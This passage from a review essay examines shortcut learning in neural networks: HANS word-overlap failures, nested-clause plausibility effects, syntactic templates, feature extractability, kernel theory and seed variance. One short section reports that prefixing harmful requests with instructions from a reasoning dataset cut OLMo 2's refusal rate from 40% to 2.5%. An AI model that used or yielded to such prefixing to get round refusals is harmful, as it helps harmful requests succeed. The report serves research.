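|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
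| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% |

By 2024, the best models no longer got examples like the lawyer and the judge wrong, but HANS had been public for years and may have been in their training data. GPT-4 was still wrong on about a quarter of the subsequence cases, and adding a few irrelevant words to ordinary pairs lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Their figures support this only for prompts with worked examples. With those prompts, accuracy on the word-overlap cases fell from 75.3% for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to 48.5% for the 13-billion model and 3.6% for the 70-billion model. Without worked examples, the largest model beat the smallest on two of the three heuristics and roughly matched it on the third.

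A score near zero on these cases doesn't prove that a model uses overlap, since a model that always answers "entailment" would get the same score. Ordinary pairs help to distinguish these explanations, because the three answers are equally common there and a constant answer scores 33%. With worked examples, Llama 2 70B scored 57.8% on ordinary pairs, so its answers must have depended on the pair. ChatGLM3-6B scored 0% on all three kinds of distinguishing case and 35.6% on ordinary pairs, so it was probably repeating one answer.

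Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the word-overlap cases from 3.6% to 66.2% when the prompt included worked examples. But GPT-4's accuracy on the subsequence cases fell from 73.5% to 61.3% when it was asked to reason step by step without worked examples.

### More nesting, more reliance on plausibility

If a model substitutes an easier feature because the structure is hard to perceive, then making the structure gradually harder should gradually increase the substitution. HANS can't show this because its sentences don't come in graded levels of difficulty. Nested clauses do:

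- The cat that the dog chased meowed.
- The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed.
- The cat that the dog that the boy that the teacher knew saw chased meowed.

In simpler English sentences, a verb usually stands close to its subject, so a model can match the two by looking at neighbouring words. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) explains that a nested clause defeats this rule by putting another noun in between. In the first sentence, the noun nearest to "meowed" on its left is "dog". The model has to keep track of a separate subject and verb for each clause. (The same paper finds that training on such sentences leads language models towards hierarchical rules, presumably because neighbouring words no longer suffice.)

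*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a set of 9,720 comprehension questions about 360 such sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences are plausible, like the ones above. In the other half, each participant does something that would suit another participant, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The grammar is the same in both halves, so a model should do equally well on both if it relies only on grammar, and better on the plausible half if it relies on what usually happens in the world.

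There are six questions about each participant. The easiest two ask what the participant did and who acted on it. These are the percentages of correct answers to the easy questions when the models answered without reasoning first, with plausible sentences before the slash and implausible ones after it:

| Nested clauses | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 95.4 | 97.2 / 98.3 | 99.6 / 95.3 |
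| 2 | 88.4 / 81.8 | 90.1 / 66.7 | 74.8 / 60.9 |
| 3 | 84.1 / 66.9 | 81.7 / 54.2 | 68.4 / 48.9 |
| 4 | 87.0 / 53.0 | 70.2 / 37.3 | 58.8 / 33.0 |
| 5 | 83.9 / 51.0 | 62.6 / 32.5 | 54.0 / 26.3 |
| 6 | 80.9 / 43.0 | 54.6 / 32.7 | 45.6 / 20.1 |

With one nested clause, accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences differed by at most 4 points. With four, the gap was between 26 and 34 points. Beyond four, the gap stayed roughly level for Claude and DeepSeek and shrank for Gemini, whose accuracy on plausible sentences was also falling.

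A small calculation helps to interpret these gaps. Suppose a model works out the structure for a share s of the questions and otherwise gives the most plausible answer. Suppose also that the plausible answer is right for a share g of the plausible sentences and never right for the implausible ones. The model then scores s + (1 − s)g on plausible sentences and s on implausible ones, and the gap is

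(1 − s)g.

For DeepSeek, g stayed between 32% and 39% from two nested clauses to six, while s fell from 61% to 20%. So its gap widened because it failed to recover the structure more often, while plausibility led to the right answer in about the same share of those failures. Over the same range, g rose from 36% to 66% for Claude and fell from 70% to 33% for Gemini, but s fell for all three models.

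This is the closest of these experiments to a dose-response test of the first premise, and the result mostly supports it. But the two halves of CenterBench differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, which use many short verbs like "saw" and "chased". The implausible ones use verbs distinctive of some animal, job or vehicle, such as "scavenged from" or "took food orders from". In a row of seven such verbs, it is harder to tell where one ends and the next begins, and every added clause makes this worse. Some of the growth in the gap could therefore come from the verbs. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that plausibility can't be separated from how often words occur together, which is reasonable but doesn't address the form of the verbs. Using the same verbs in both halves would control for that.

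The effect also depended heavily on the question. Averaged over all six question types and the three models, the gap at six nested clauses was just over 9 points. Plausibility made a difference of only 1.8 points on questions like "What did the entity that was chased do?", even though these require a model to follow two links. The paper also reports median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek across depths and question types. These medians are hard to reconcile with its breakdown of each model's accuracy by depth and three difficulty levels, where 14 of Claude's 18 gaps are below 10 points.

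The models also answered the questions after reasoning (with DeepSeek-R1 in place of DeepSeek-V3). This makes the structure easier to recover without changing the sentences, and it gave these gaps on the easy questions, in percentage points:

| Nested clauses | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −8.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
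| 5 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 20.7 |

With reasoning, Gemini and DeepSeek still developed a gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences, but at four nested clauses instead of two. Claude's gap at six clauses shrank from 37.9 points to 2.7, mainly because its accuracy on implausible sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9%. Reasoning seems to have delayed the substitution of plausibility for grammar in two models and nearly removed it in the third, which is good evidence that the difficulty of the structure caused it.

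Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models with people, for whom the effect of plausibility didn't grow steadily with nesting. Plausibility made no difference with one nested clause, helped with two and four, and hurt with three. However, this was a pilot that stopped at four clauses and had 24 volunteers, each of whom saw one sentence. Each percentage comes from 18 answers about a single sentence. People's accuracy on plausible sentences rose from 39% with three clauses to 72% with four, which reflects the particular sentences more than the nesting. A larger study might well find a steady effect in people too. Psychologists have long known that readers settle for a plausible misreading. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in one experiment said Jerry had played the violin.

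### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

A model can use a sentence's grammar as a shortcut when a certain grammatical pattern usually goes with a certain kind of answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, study *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with the same template.

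To see how this comes about, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own template. Facts about countries, for example, all had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then tested the models on the same kinds of facts, once with the template from training and once with a template that belonged to another area. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion weights:

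| Wording | Usual template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference within the usual template, even though it reversed the meaning. Changing the template affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones.

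The last row doesn't fit the example about Paris. By the paper's criteria, a model that links templates (patterns of parts of speech) to subjects should do well with both antonyms and random words that fit the template, but these models did well only with antonyms. They may have relied on a mixture of the pattern and familiar words.

Shaib and colleagues also found accuracy drops in released models, including GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the sentiment of tweets, with the instructions reworded using synonyms, it scored 0.69 on the "in-domain" templates and 0.36 on the others. But they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so part of this gap would appear in any model that does worse with some instructions than others. Separately, they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm what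 data these models were trained on.

The consequences for safety are clearer. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refused 40% of a sample of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers began each request with an instruction from a reasoning dataset that contained no refusals, the model refused only 2.5%. Instructions from a mathematics dataset had mixed effects and sometimes raised the refusal rate. The model had evidently learned to refuse partly based on how a request looks. The study didn't include reasoning models.

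### When using a cue is reasonable

Word overlap and plausibility are often good evidence. If nine out of ten sentence pairs with high word overlap are entailments, a model that can't tell who did what to whom should answer "entailment". Likewise, a reader who loses track of a sentence about a doctor, a patient and a prescription should guess that the doctor did the prescribing.

How far this excuses BERT depends on how reliably it could read the roles. Suppose its reading is correct with probability r, and it indicates that the roles don't match. Given that 90% of overlapping pairs are entailments, the probability that this pair is one too is

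0.9(1 − r) / (0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r).

This is 69% if r is 0.8, 50% if r is 0.9 and 8% if r is 0.99. So a model that reads roles correctly less than 90% of the time would do best to rely on overlap every time, and would score 0% on the distinguishing cases in HANS. Probes on BERT achieved accuracy only slightly above this threshold, so the puzzle is smaller than it first looks.

There are two reasons to think BERT was nevertheless ignoring usable information. HANS sentences are short and simple, so BERT probably read them more reliably than average. The same pretrained model also did very well after fine-tuning that included HANS-like examples, which it couldn't have done with unreliable information about roles. This isn't conclusive, because the added examples may also have improved its reading. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before), but overlapping pairs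 are so rare in MNLI that a loss on them would barely show. People also found HANS hard, but whereas BERT's errors were nearly all in one direction, online workers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs.

For nested clauses, the growing gap doesn't show that plausibility overrides grammar, because a model using plausibility rationally would also rely on it more as the structure gets harder to recover. Once the model has recovered the structure, the gap should close if it was using plausibility rationally and remain if plausibility overrides grammar. By this test, Claude's use of plausibility looks mostly reasonable given what it could work out without reasoning first.

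Gemini is harder to judge. Asked who read rights to the mailman in a sentence where the teacher did, it replied that "no one in this sentence directly reads rights to the mailman". It may have recovered the structure and rejected it as absurd, or never recovered it. (Claude answered correctly after 601 tokens of reasoning, and DeepSeek after 3,498.)

One result counts against a purely rational use of plausibility. When asked about the consequence of a participant's involvement, the models did worse on plausible sentences (14.8% correct) than on implausible ones (20.4%). Grammar and world knowledge agree in a plausible sentence, so combining them sensibly shouldn't lower accuracy. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events. Alternatively, the models may answer "none" more readily when a sentence makes little sense, and "none"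 is the right answer for one participant in every sentence.

Shaib and colleagues' experiment may be the clearest case of a model relying on sentence patterns reasonably. The researchers deliberately worded the templates so neutrally that they don't indicate which fact is wanted. "X is associated with" could call for a country, an occupation or an employer, and in training the template was the best clue to which. A model that uses this clue isn't ignoring any information in the sentence. When a model complies with a harmful request because of the instruction in front of it, however, it is disregarding a plain statement of what the user wants.

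Whether a cue is ever relevant also affects how to look for a shortcut inside a model. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes cues like word overlap, which a model needs to compare two sentences, from irrelevant ones like a double exclamation mark. In its experiments on artificial data, irrelevant cues became harder to extract from a trained network as their correlation with the label weakened, while relevant cues stayed easy to extract even when they had no correlation with the label. A probe that finds word overlap in a model's representations therefore can't show that the model relies on it as a shortcut, and a designer would still need distinguishing cases like those in HANS to find out.

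## Which feature a network uses when several fit the data

MNLI can't show whether BERT relied on word overlap because it was easy to extract or because few training pairs contradicted it, since nobody controls how noticeable or reliable the features in MNLI are. Other experiments use artificial datasets in which researchers can set both.

### Two features of adjustable strength

Hermann and colleagues generate examples from two classes. Each example contains two hidden numbers, one for the target feature and one for the shortcut. Each number follows a bell curve whose mean is positive for one class and the same distance below zero for the other. The standard deviation is always 1, so the size of the mean determines how often the number's sign matches the class. A mean of about 1.28 makes a feature 90% predictive, and a mean of about 1.04 makes it 85% predictive.

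To create the network's input, a program multiplies each of these two numbers by an *amplification* factor, spreads each result over 100 input values in a random pattern, and adds the two patterns together. If the factor is 64 for the shortcut and 1 for the target, the shortcut dominates the input. The program adds no noise, so the input still determines both numbers exactly. Amplification therefore changes a feature's availability but not its predictivity. A second method, *nesting*, passes a feature through several layers of a random network, whose effect the trained network then has to undo.

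Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little, because the target and the shortcut carry partly different information about the class. In the main experiments, their correlation within each class is 0.6. With a 90% target and an 85% shortcut, the ideal classifier gives the target about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues score a network's reliance on the shortcut from −1 to 1, then subtract the ideal classifier's score to get the network's *shortcut bias*.

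When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the target even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias grew as the researchers added layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), than in purely linear networks, which were relatively unbiased. In the nesting experiments, networks relied more on a lightly nested shortcut than on a deeply nested target.

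The same thing happened with images. In one experiment, the colour of a circle represented the shortcut and the colour of a square represented the target. The image network ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. In another, the network had to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs with a land or water background. The bird matched the correct label 99% of the time, but the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network more accurate when the bird and background didn't match.

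These experiments are good evidence for the first premise of the argument about proxy goals, since the researchers changed how available each feature was and the networks' choices changed accordingly. They also suggest that the premise needs rewording. A network can readily perceive a less available feature when it is the only one in the input, but passes over it when a more available one is also present. Similarly, models that could extract leg counts from altered pictures may not have used them because a remembered fact was more available.

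### Why the louder feature wins

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the *neural tangent kernel*, a function that describes how training on one example changes a network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, which makes the network's behaviour much easier to calculate. The kernel has *eigenfunctions*, patterns over the inputs that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. If pattern A has ten times the eigenvalue of pattern B, the network will have removed only about 21% of its error on B by the time it has removed 90% of its error on A.

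Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplification of two features and μ₁ and μ₂ their means. Hermann and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the first feature if

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0,

and more sensitive to the second if this is negative. Amplification and predictivity can therefore substitute for each other. For an 85% shortcut and a 90% target, the shortcut wins once its amplification is 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times as large. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference. The kernel of a linear network has only one relevant eigenfunction in this setting, so rescaling a feature changes the size of the output but not its shape. The ReLU kernel has two, and rescaling changes the mixture.

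The threshold of 1.24 may not apply to real networks, because the proof assumes that examples of a class hardly vary and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. The proof also measures sensitivity very indirectly, using derivatives of how much the output changes when a feature is rescaled. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features, and only the ninth differs. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The experiments on depth used an amplification ratio of 64.

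Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks are not safe from shortcuts either. They drop the assumption that examples of a class hardly vary and consider data that form clusters of unequal size. In a typical collection of bird photographs, for example, most water birds are on water and only a few on land. Lim and colleagues prove that the directions of large clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues, so a linear network learns them faster. Their influence also persists after training. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the weight of a cluster that contains a share π of the examples is

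πm / (V + πm²),

where m is the distance of the cluster's centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, a large cluster with 47.5% of the examples and a small one with 2.5%. If V is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster has ten times the influence. If V is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance matters only because the examples vary, which is why an analysis that assumes little variation can miss it.

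The two results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues studied the effect of making one feature more prominent, while Lim and colleagues studied what happens when most examples share a feature. The second paper also weakens a competing explanation, that networks learn shortcuts because training tends to maximise the *margin* between classes. Lim and colleagues analysed a method that controls the margin by penalising large outputs, and the preference for large clusters remained.

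### How many distinguishing cases a network needs

A designer can discourage a model from using a shortcut by adding examples that contradict it. Lovering and colleagues tested how many such examples are needed, and whether the number depends on how easily the model can extract the shortcut and the target feature. They measured relative extractability as MDL(s)/MDL(t), the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the target. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract.

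They began with sequences of ten numbers and a small network that reads them in order. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. There were four versions of the target, with these description lengths in kilobits:

| Target feature | Shortcut | Target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
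| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

At first, each of the 200,000 training sequences contained either both features or neither. The researchers then replaced some of them with distinguishing cases, in which the shortcut was present and the target absent. When the target was "contains a 1", replacing 0.1% of the sequences was enough for the network to make no errors, which means 200 examples. When the target was "first equals last", the network still relied on the 2 even when a large portion of the data contradicted it. (The highest rate they tried was 50%, or 100,000 examples.)

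The description lengths in the last two rows are too long, because sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any probe would take only 200 kilobits. Lovering and colleagues explain that the probes overfitted to the small early blocks and then predicted later labels worse than chance. The order of the four targets is plausible, but the exact values mean little. This experiment also can't show how the number of cases changes when the two features are closer in difficulty, because there are no values between 0.002 and 1.26.

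The second experiment covers more of that range, using English sentences and five language models, including BERT. The models had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. In one dataset, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a distinguishing case because it has the singular noun but the wrong verb form. Other shortcuts included sentence length, tense and the presence of certain words. The experiment used 20 such datasets, each with about 2,000 training sentences.

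For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of distinguishing cases at which the model was nearly perfect, then correlated that rate with description length. If the ratio predicted the rank order of these rates perfectly, its correlation with them would be −1, because an easier target should need fewer distinguishing cases.

| Model | Correlation with the ratio | Correlation with the shortcut's description length alone |
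|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| GloVe with a small network | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

So extractability and the rate of distinguishing cases together predict quite well which feature a model will use. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 used the target even if no training sentence contradicted the shortcut. The paper emphasises the ratio, but for most of the models the shortcut's description length predicts nearly as well by itself. This would help a designer, who can often measure a shortcut like sentence length more easily than the intended structure.

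These correlations cover only 20 datasets, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they don't establish causation. Whatever makes a feature hard to extract might also affect the model's choice in some other way. The amplification experiments partly address this problem, although they used different networks and data.

The results also make BERT's use of word overlap less surprising. Pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up only 0.07% of MNLI's training data, which is below the lowest nonzero rate Lovering and colleagues tried. In their number sequences, 0.1% was enough only when the target was at least as easy as the shortcut. They didn't measure the description length of word overlap, so applying their results to it is an extrapolation.

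### Measuring features before training

Before training, a network's weights are random, but its layers still carry information about the input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether this information predicts which features the network will rely on after training. They generated images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and trained linear probes to read each feature from the upper layers of untrained image networks. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

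They then trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. Colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture, in both network designs. In AlexNet, the probe decoded shape less accurately after training with colour than before any training, so training had partly suppressed shape even though it was perfectly predictive.

A further experiment tested directly which of two features a network uses. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half contained a hard feature, which requires combining inputs nonlinearly. The hard feature was always 90% predictive, but the network relied on the easy one even when that was only 80% predictive, which lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points. The easy feature had again been easier to read from the network before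 training.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more features at once in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together. One class might consist of small red squares and another of large blue ellipses. To find out which feature a network used, they tested it on images that mixed these properties, such as a small blue ellipse. Three quite different network designs all relied on colour, scoring nearly 100% on tests where colour defined the answer. Two of them did no better than guessing when any of the other three features defined it. The ranking of the features was largely stable over ten random starts.

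As a measure of difficulty, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of one network that could learn each feature by itself:

| Feature | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which the ResNet-20 network preferred the features. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size took its place.

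A random ranking of four features would be right one time in 24, and a random ranking of three one time in six, so each study by itself is modest evidence. Another measurement by Scimeca and colleagues gives a slightly different order. They took networks that relied on a given feature, disturbed their weights, retrained them, and measured how large a disturbance it took to make them switch to another feature. Colour was again the most stable, but shape came second and size third. A designer could have predicted colour with some confidence, but which feature comes second depends on the measure.

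### The amount of data

Most of these experiments hold the size of the training set fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network's preference depends on it. They model a network as if it were compressing the training labels into as few bits as possible. With N training examples, using a feature costs

L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule based on that feature, and c is the average number of bits needed to encode a label once the rule has made its prediction. A simple shortcut has a small L, and a predictive feature has a small c. The shortcut is therefore cheaper in small datasets, and the more predictive feature is cheaper in large ones.

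Hermann and Lampinen, for example, trained networks on 256 strings of zeros and ones. An easy feature that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits per label to encode, and a harder one that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47. The harder feature saves about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits in total. If it takes over 65 more bits to describe than the easy feature, the theory predicts that a network will use the easy one. With 10,000 examples the saving would be about 2,500 bits, and the network might well switch to the harder feature. Hermann and Lampinen's result may therefore depend as much on the size of their dataset as on the two features.

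Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but less reliable cue. A watermark at the edge of the image was very reliable, but using it required memorising many patterns. For each feature, they estimated L by training a network on images in which all the other features were shuffled. From these estimates, they calculated the number of examples at which a network's preferred feature should change. Across all their settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed numbers was 0.976.

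More data moves a network from a shortcut to the intended feature only if the intended feature is the more predictive of the two. In the watermark experiment, networks trained on little data relied on the digit, as the designer wanted. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, because these were more predictive in training.

This also makes Lovering and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They express the evidence against a shortcut as a percentage, but by Marty and colleagues' formula the number of distinguishing cases should matter too. For example, 0.1% means 200 cases among the number sequences but only two among the English sentences. Varying the size of the dataset while keeping the percentage constant would show whether a designer should pay attention to the percentage or the number of cases.

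### Three explanations and where they differ

One explanation for these preferences is that networks favour simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues build on earlier theory that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. The probability of a function with complexity K is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. If most weight settings that fit the data compute a simple function, training will probably end at one of them.

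Lovering et al. and Hermann & Lampinen instead emphasise *ease of extraction*, which depends on what the network's representations already contain when training starts. So the same feature can be easy for one network to extract and hard for another.

A third view is that networks learn *simple statistics first*, and turn to more complex patterns only if errors remain. A footnote in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this well appreciated in the literature. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, make it precise for a broad class of kernels. They split the variation in a set of images into independent directions, such as overall brightness. The kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in these directions. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances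 of the directions it uses, counting repeats, multiplied by a constant that depends on its degree.

Suppose brightness has a variance of 0.1 and some fine detail has a variance of 0.001. Ignoring the constants, the eigenvalue is 0.1 for brightness, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a quadratic function of brightness, and 0.001 for the detail. So a network should learn the quadratic function before the detail, even though the detail requires only a linear rule. Karkada and colleagues predicted how the error of kernel methods falls with more data on several sets of real images. They also found that ordinary networks learned polynomial functions of the images in one of these sets in the predicted order.

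The three explanations often make the same prediction. Colour is simple, easy to read from an untrained network and visible in the crudest statistics of an image, so networks' preference for it doesn't favour any of them. Amplifying a feature is a better test, because a rule that reads a number is no more complex when the number is multiplied by 64. A preference for simple functions therefore gives no reason to choose the amplified feature, but networks choose it anyway. Ease of extraction explains this, and so does Karkada and colleagues' theory, because amplification raises the feature's variance.

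Whether an amplified feature counts as simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity by how many examples a network needs to learn it, and by that standard an amplified feature is probably simpler. But then simplicity is no longer a property of the function alone, and explaining the network's choice by simplicity is hard to distinguish from explaining it by ease of extraction. Lovering and colleagues' measure is similar. They retrain all of the model's weights when they measure description length, so the result reflects how quickly that model learns a feature by itself.

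The explanations also differ on whether a network's design affects which feature it uses. An abstract preference for simple functions should be much the same in every design. The stable preference for colour fits this, but the growth of the bias with depth doesn't. Neither does Geirhos and colleagues' remark that a convolutional network couldn't have used location to tell stars from moons. Designers can therefore rely more safely on measurements of their own network than on a general ranking of features by simplicity.

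As for the third explanation, the feature a network learns first may not be the one it ends up relying on. If the shortcut fits every training example, learning it removes nearly all the error, so little is left to drive the learning of other features. If it fits 95% of them, the error on the remaining 5% keeps pushing the network to learn the target feature or memorise the exceptions. Lim and colleagues' analysis suggests that the early feature often keeps more influence even then, but not always. When cluster centres lie at very different distances from the origin, a direction with a small eigenvalue can still strongly affect the final answer.

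### Unlisted features

Nearly all of these tests involve a few features that the researchers chose. Lovering and colleagues assume one target feature and one shortcut, but acknowledge that real data can contain many shortcuts. Ranking the known features correctly is of limited use if the network relies on a feature that nobody listed.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity always changed together. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But they classified ordinary test photographs perfectly, and none of the three features was enough to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue. If the researchers had tested only whether networks rely more on ethnicity than on age, the prediction would have looked successful.

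Karkada and colleagues' method ranks all polynomials of the data, so it doesn't need a list of features. In principle, that makes it the most promising answer to this objection. But its features are combinations of pixel statistics, and a designer would still have to find out that one of them corresponds to, say, a watery background. Another difficulty is that a network may use more than one feature at once. Marty and colleagues assume that it uses either one feature or the other, but their trained networks shifted gradually and may have used both for a while.

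### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Lim and colleagues measured the availability of shortcuts in real photographs and found it higher than that of the correct labels. They identified the shortcuts by looking at a trained network's answers and choosing labels by hand that matched them. This supports their explanation of why the network uses these shortcuts, but when they did this matters for the second premise, because a designer couldn't have done the same before training. The measure can also miss a weaker shortcut when a stronger one dominates the labels.

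The other measurements don't depend on the outcome in this way. Hermann and Lampinen's probes use an untrained network, and Lovering and colleagues measure each feature separately before the two compete. Still, finding a correlation across 20 datasets already tested is not the same as predicting the result for a new one. Marty and colleagues come closest to such a prediction, since they calculate a specific number of examples and compare it with what networks do.

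To measure how hard each feature is by itself, however, Marty and colleagues need images in which the other features vary independently, and they need to train networks on many different amounts of data. A designer who can produce such images already has cases that distinguish the features. It would often be simpler to train the network once and test it on those cases, or to add them to the training set. Hermann and Lampinen's method takes much less compute, since it only requires a linear probe on an untrained network, but it also needs labels for every feature the designer wants to compare.

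## How far random seeds and pretraining change the choice

Measuring extractability gives one forecast of the rule a given model will learn from a given dataset. If two training runs with the same model and data produce different rules, that forecast is wrong for at least one of them. Runs can differ because the initial weights and the order of the examples depend on a *random seed*, the number that starts a program's random-number generator.

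### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their scores on the distinguishing cases in HANS varied much more:

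| Distinguishing cases | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, all kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Word overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Word overlap, passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original HANS study had reported 0% for BERT on the swapped pairs. With another seed, it might have reported 66%.

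Some of the variation between runs is usually luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a different task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The spread on HANS is too large to be explained by this kind of luck. Each kind of pair has 1,000 examples, so luck would contribute a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points, but the standard deviation of the scores on swapped pairs was 17 points.

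*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. Those that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lie in separate *basins*, regions of low training error with higher error between them. But their scores don't form two distinct groups. If every run had scored either 5% or 55%, a mean of 28% would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. The actual standard deviation was 12 points, so most runs scored between those two values.

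The table is also evidence against the objection that seeds make prediction impossible. All 100 runs failed on passives, and even the best run got only 14% of the subsequence cases right, so a prediction of these failures would have been correct for every run. But every run started from the same pretrained BERT, so part of this consistency might come from that single pretraining run.

### Underspecified training

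In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on HANS again varied widely and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

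D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. They contrast this with cases where a shortcut improves accuracy during training. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks could reflect information that wasn't in the picture, so a model that ignored them would have been less accurate. We would expect every run to use such a shortcut, so the choice is easy to predict. When training is underspecified, the shortcut and the intended rule are equally accurate, and the seed may determine which one the model learns.

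Word overlap in MNLI is close to the underspecified case, since few training pairs contradict the heuristic. A designer therefore can't use ordinary accuracy to choose which run to keep. Across the 100 models, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Across 50 training runs of one design, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones.

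### Runs that split between two rules

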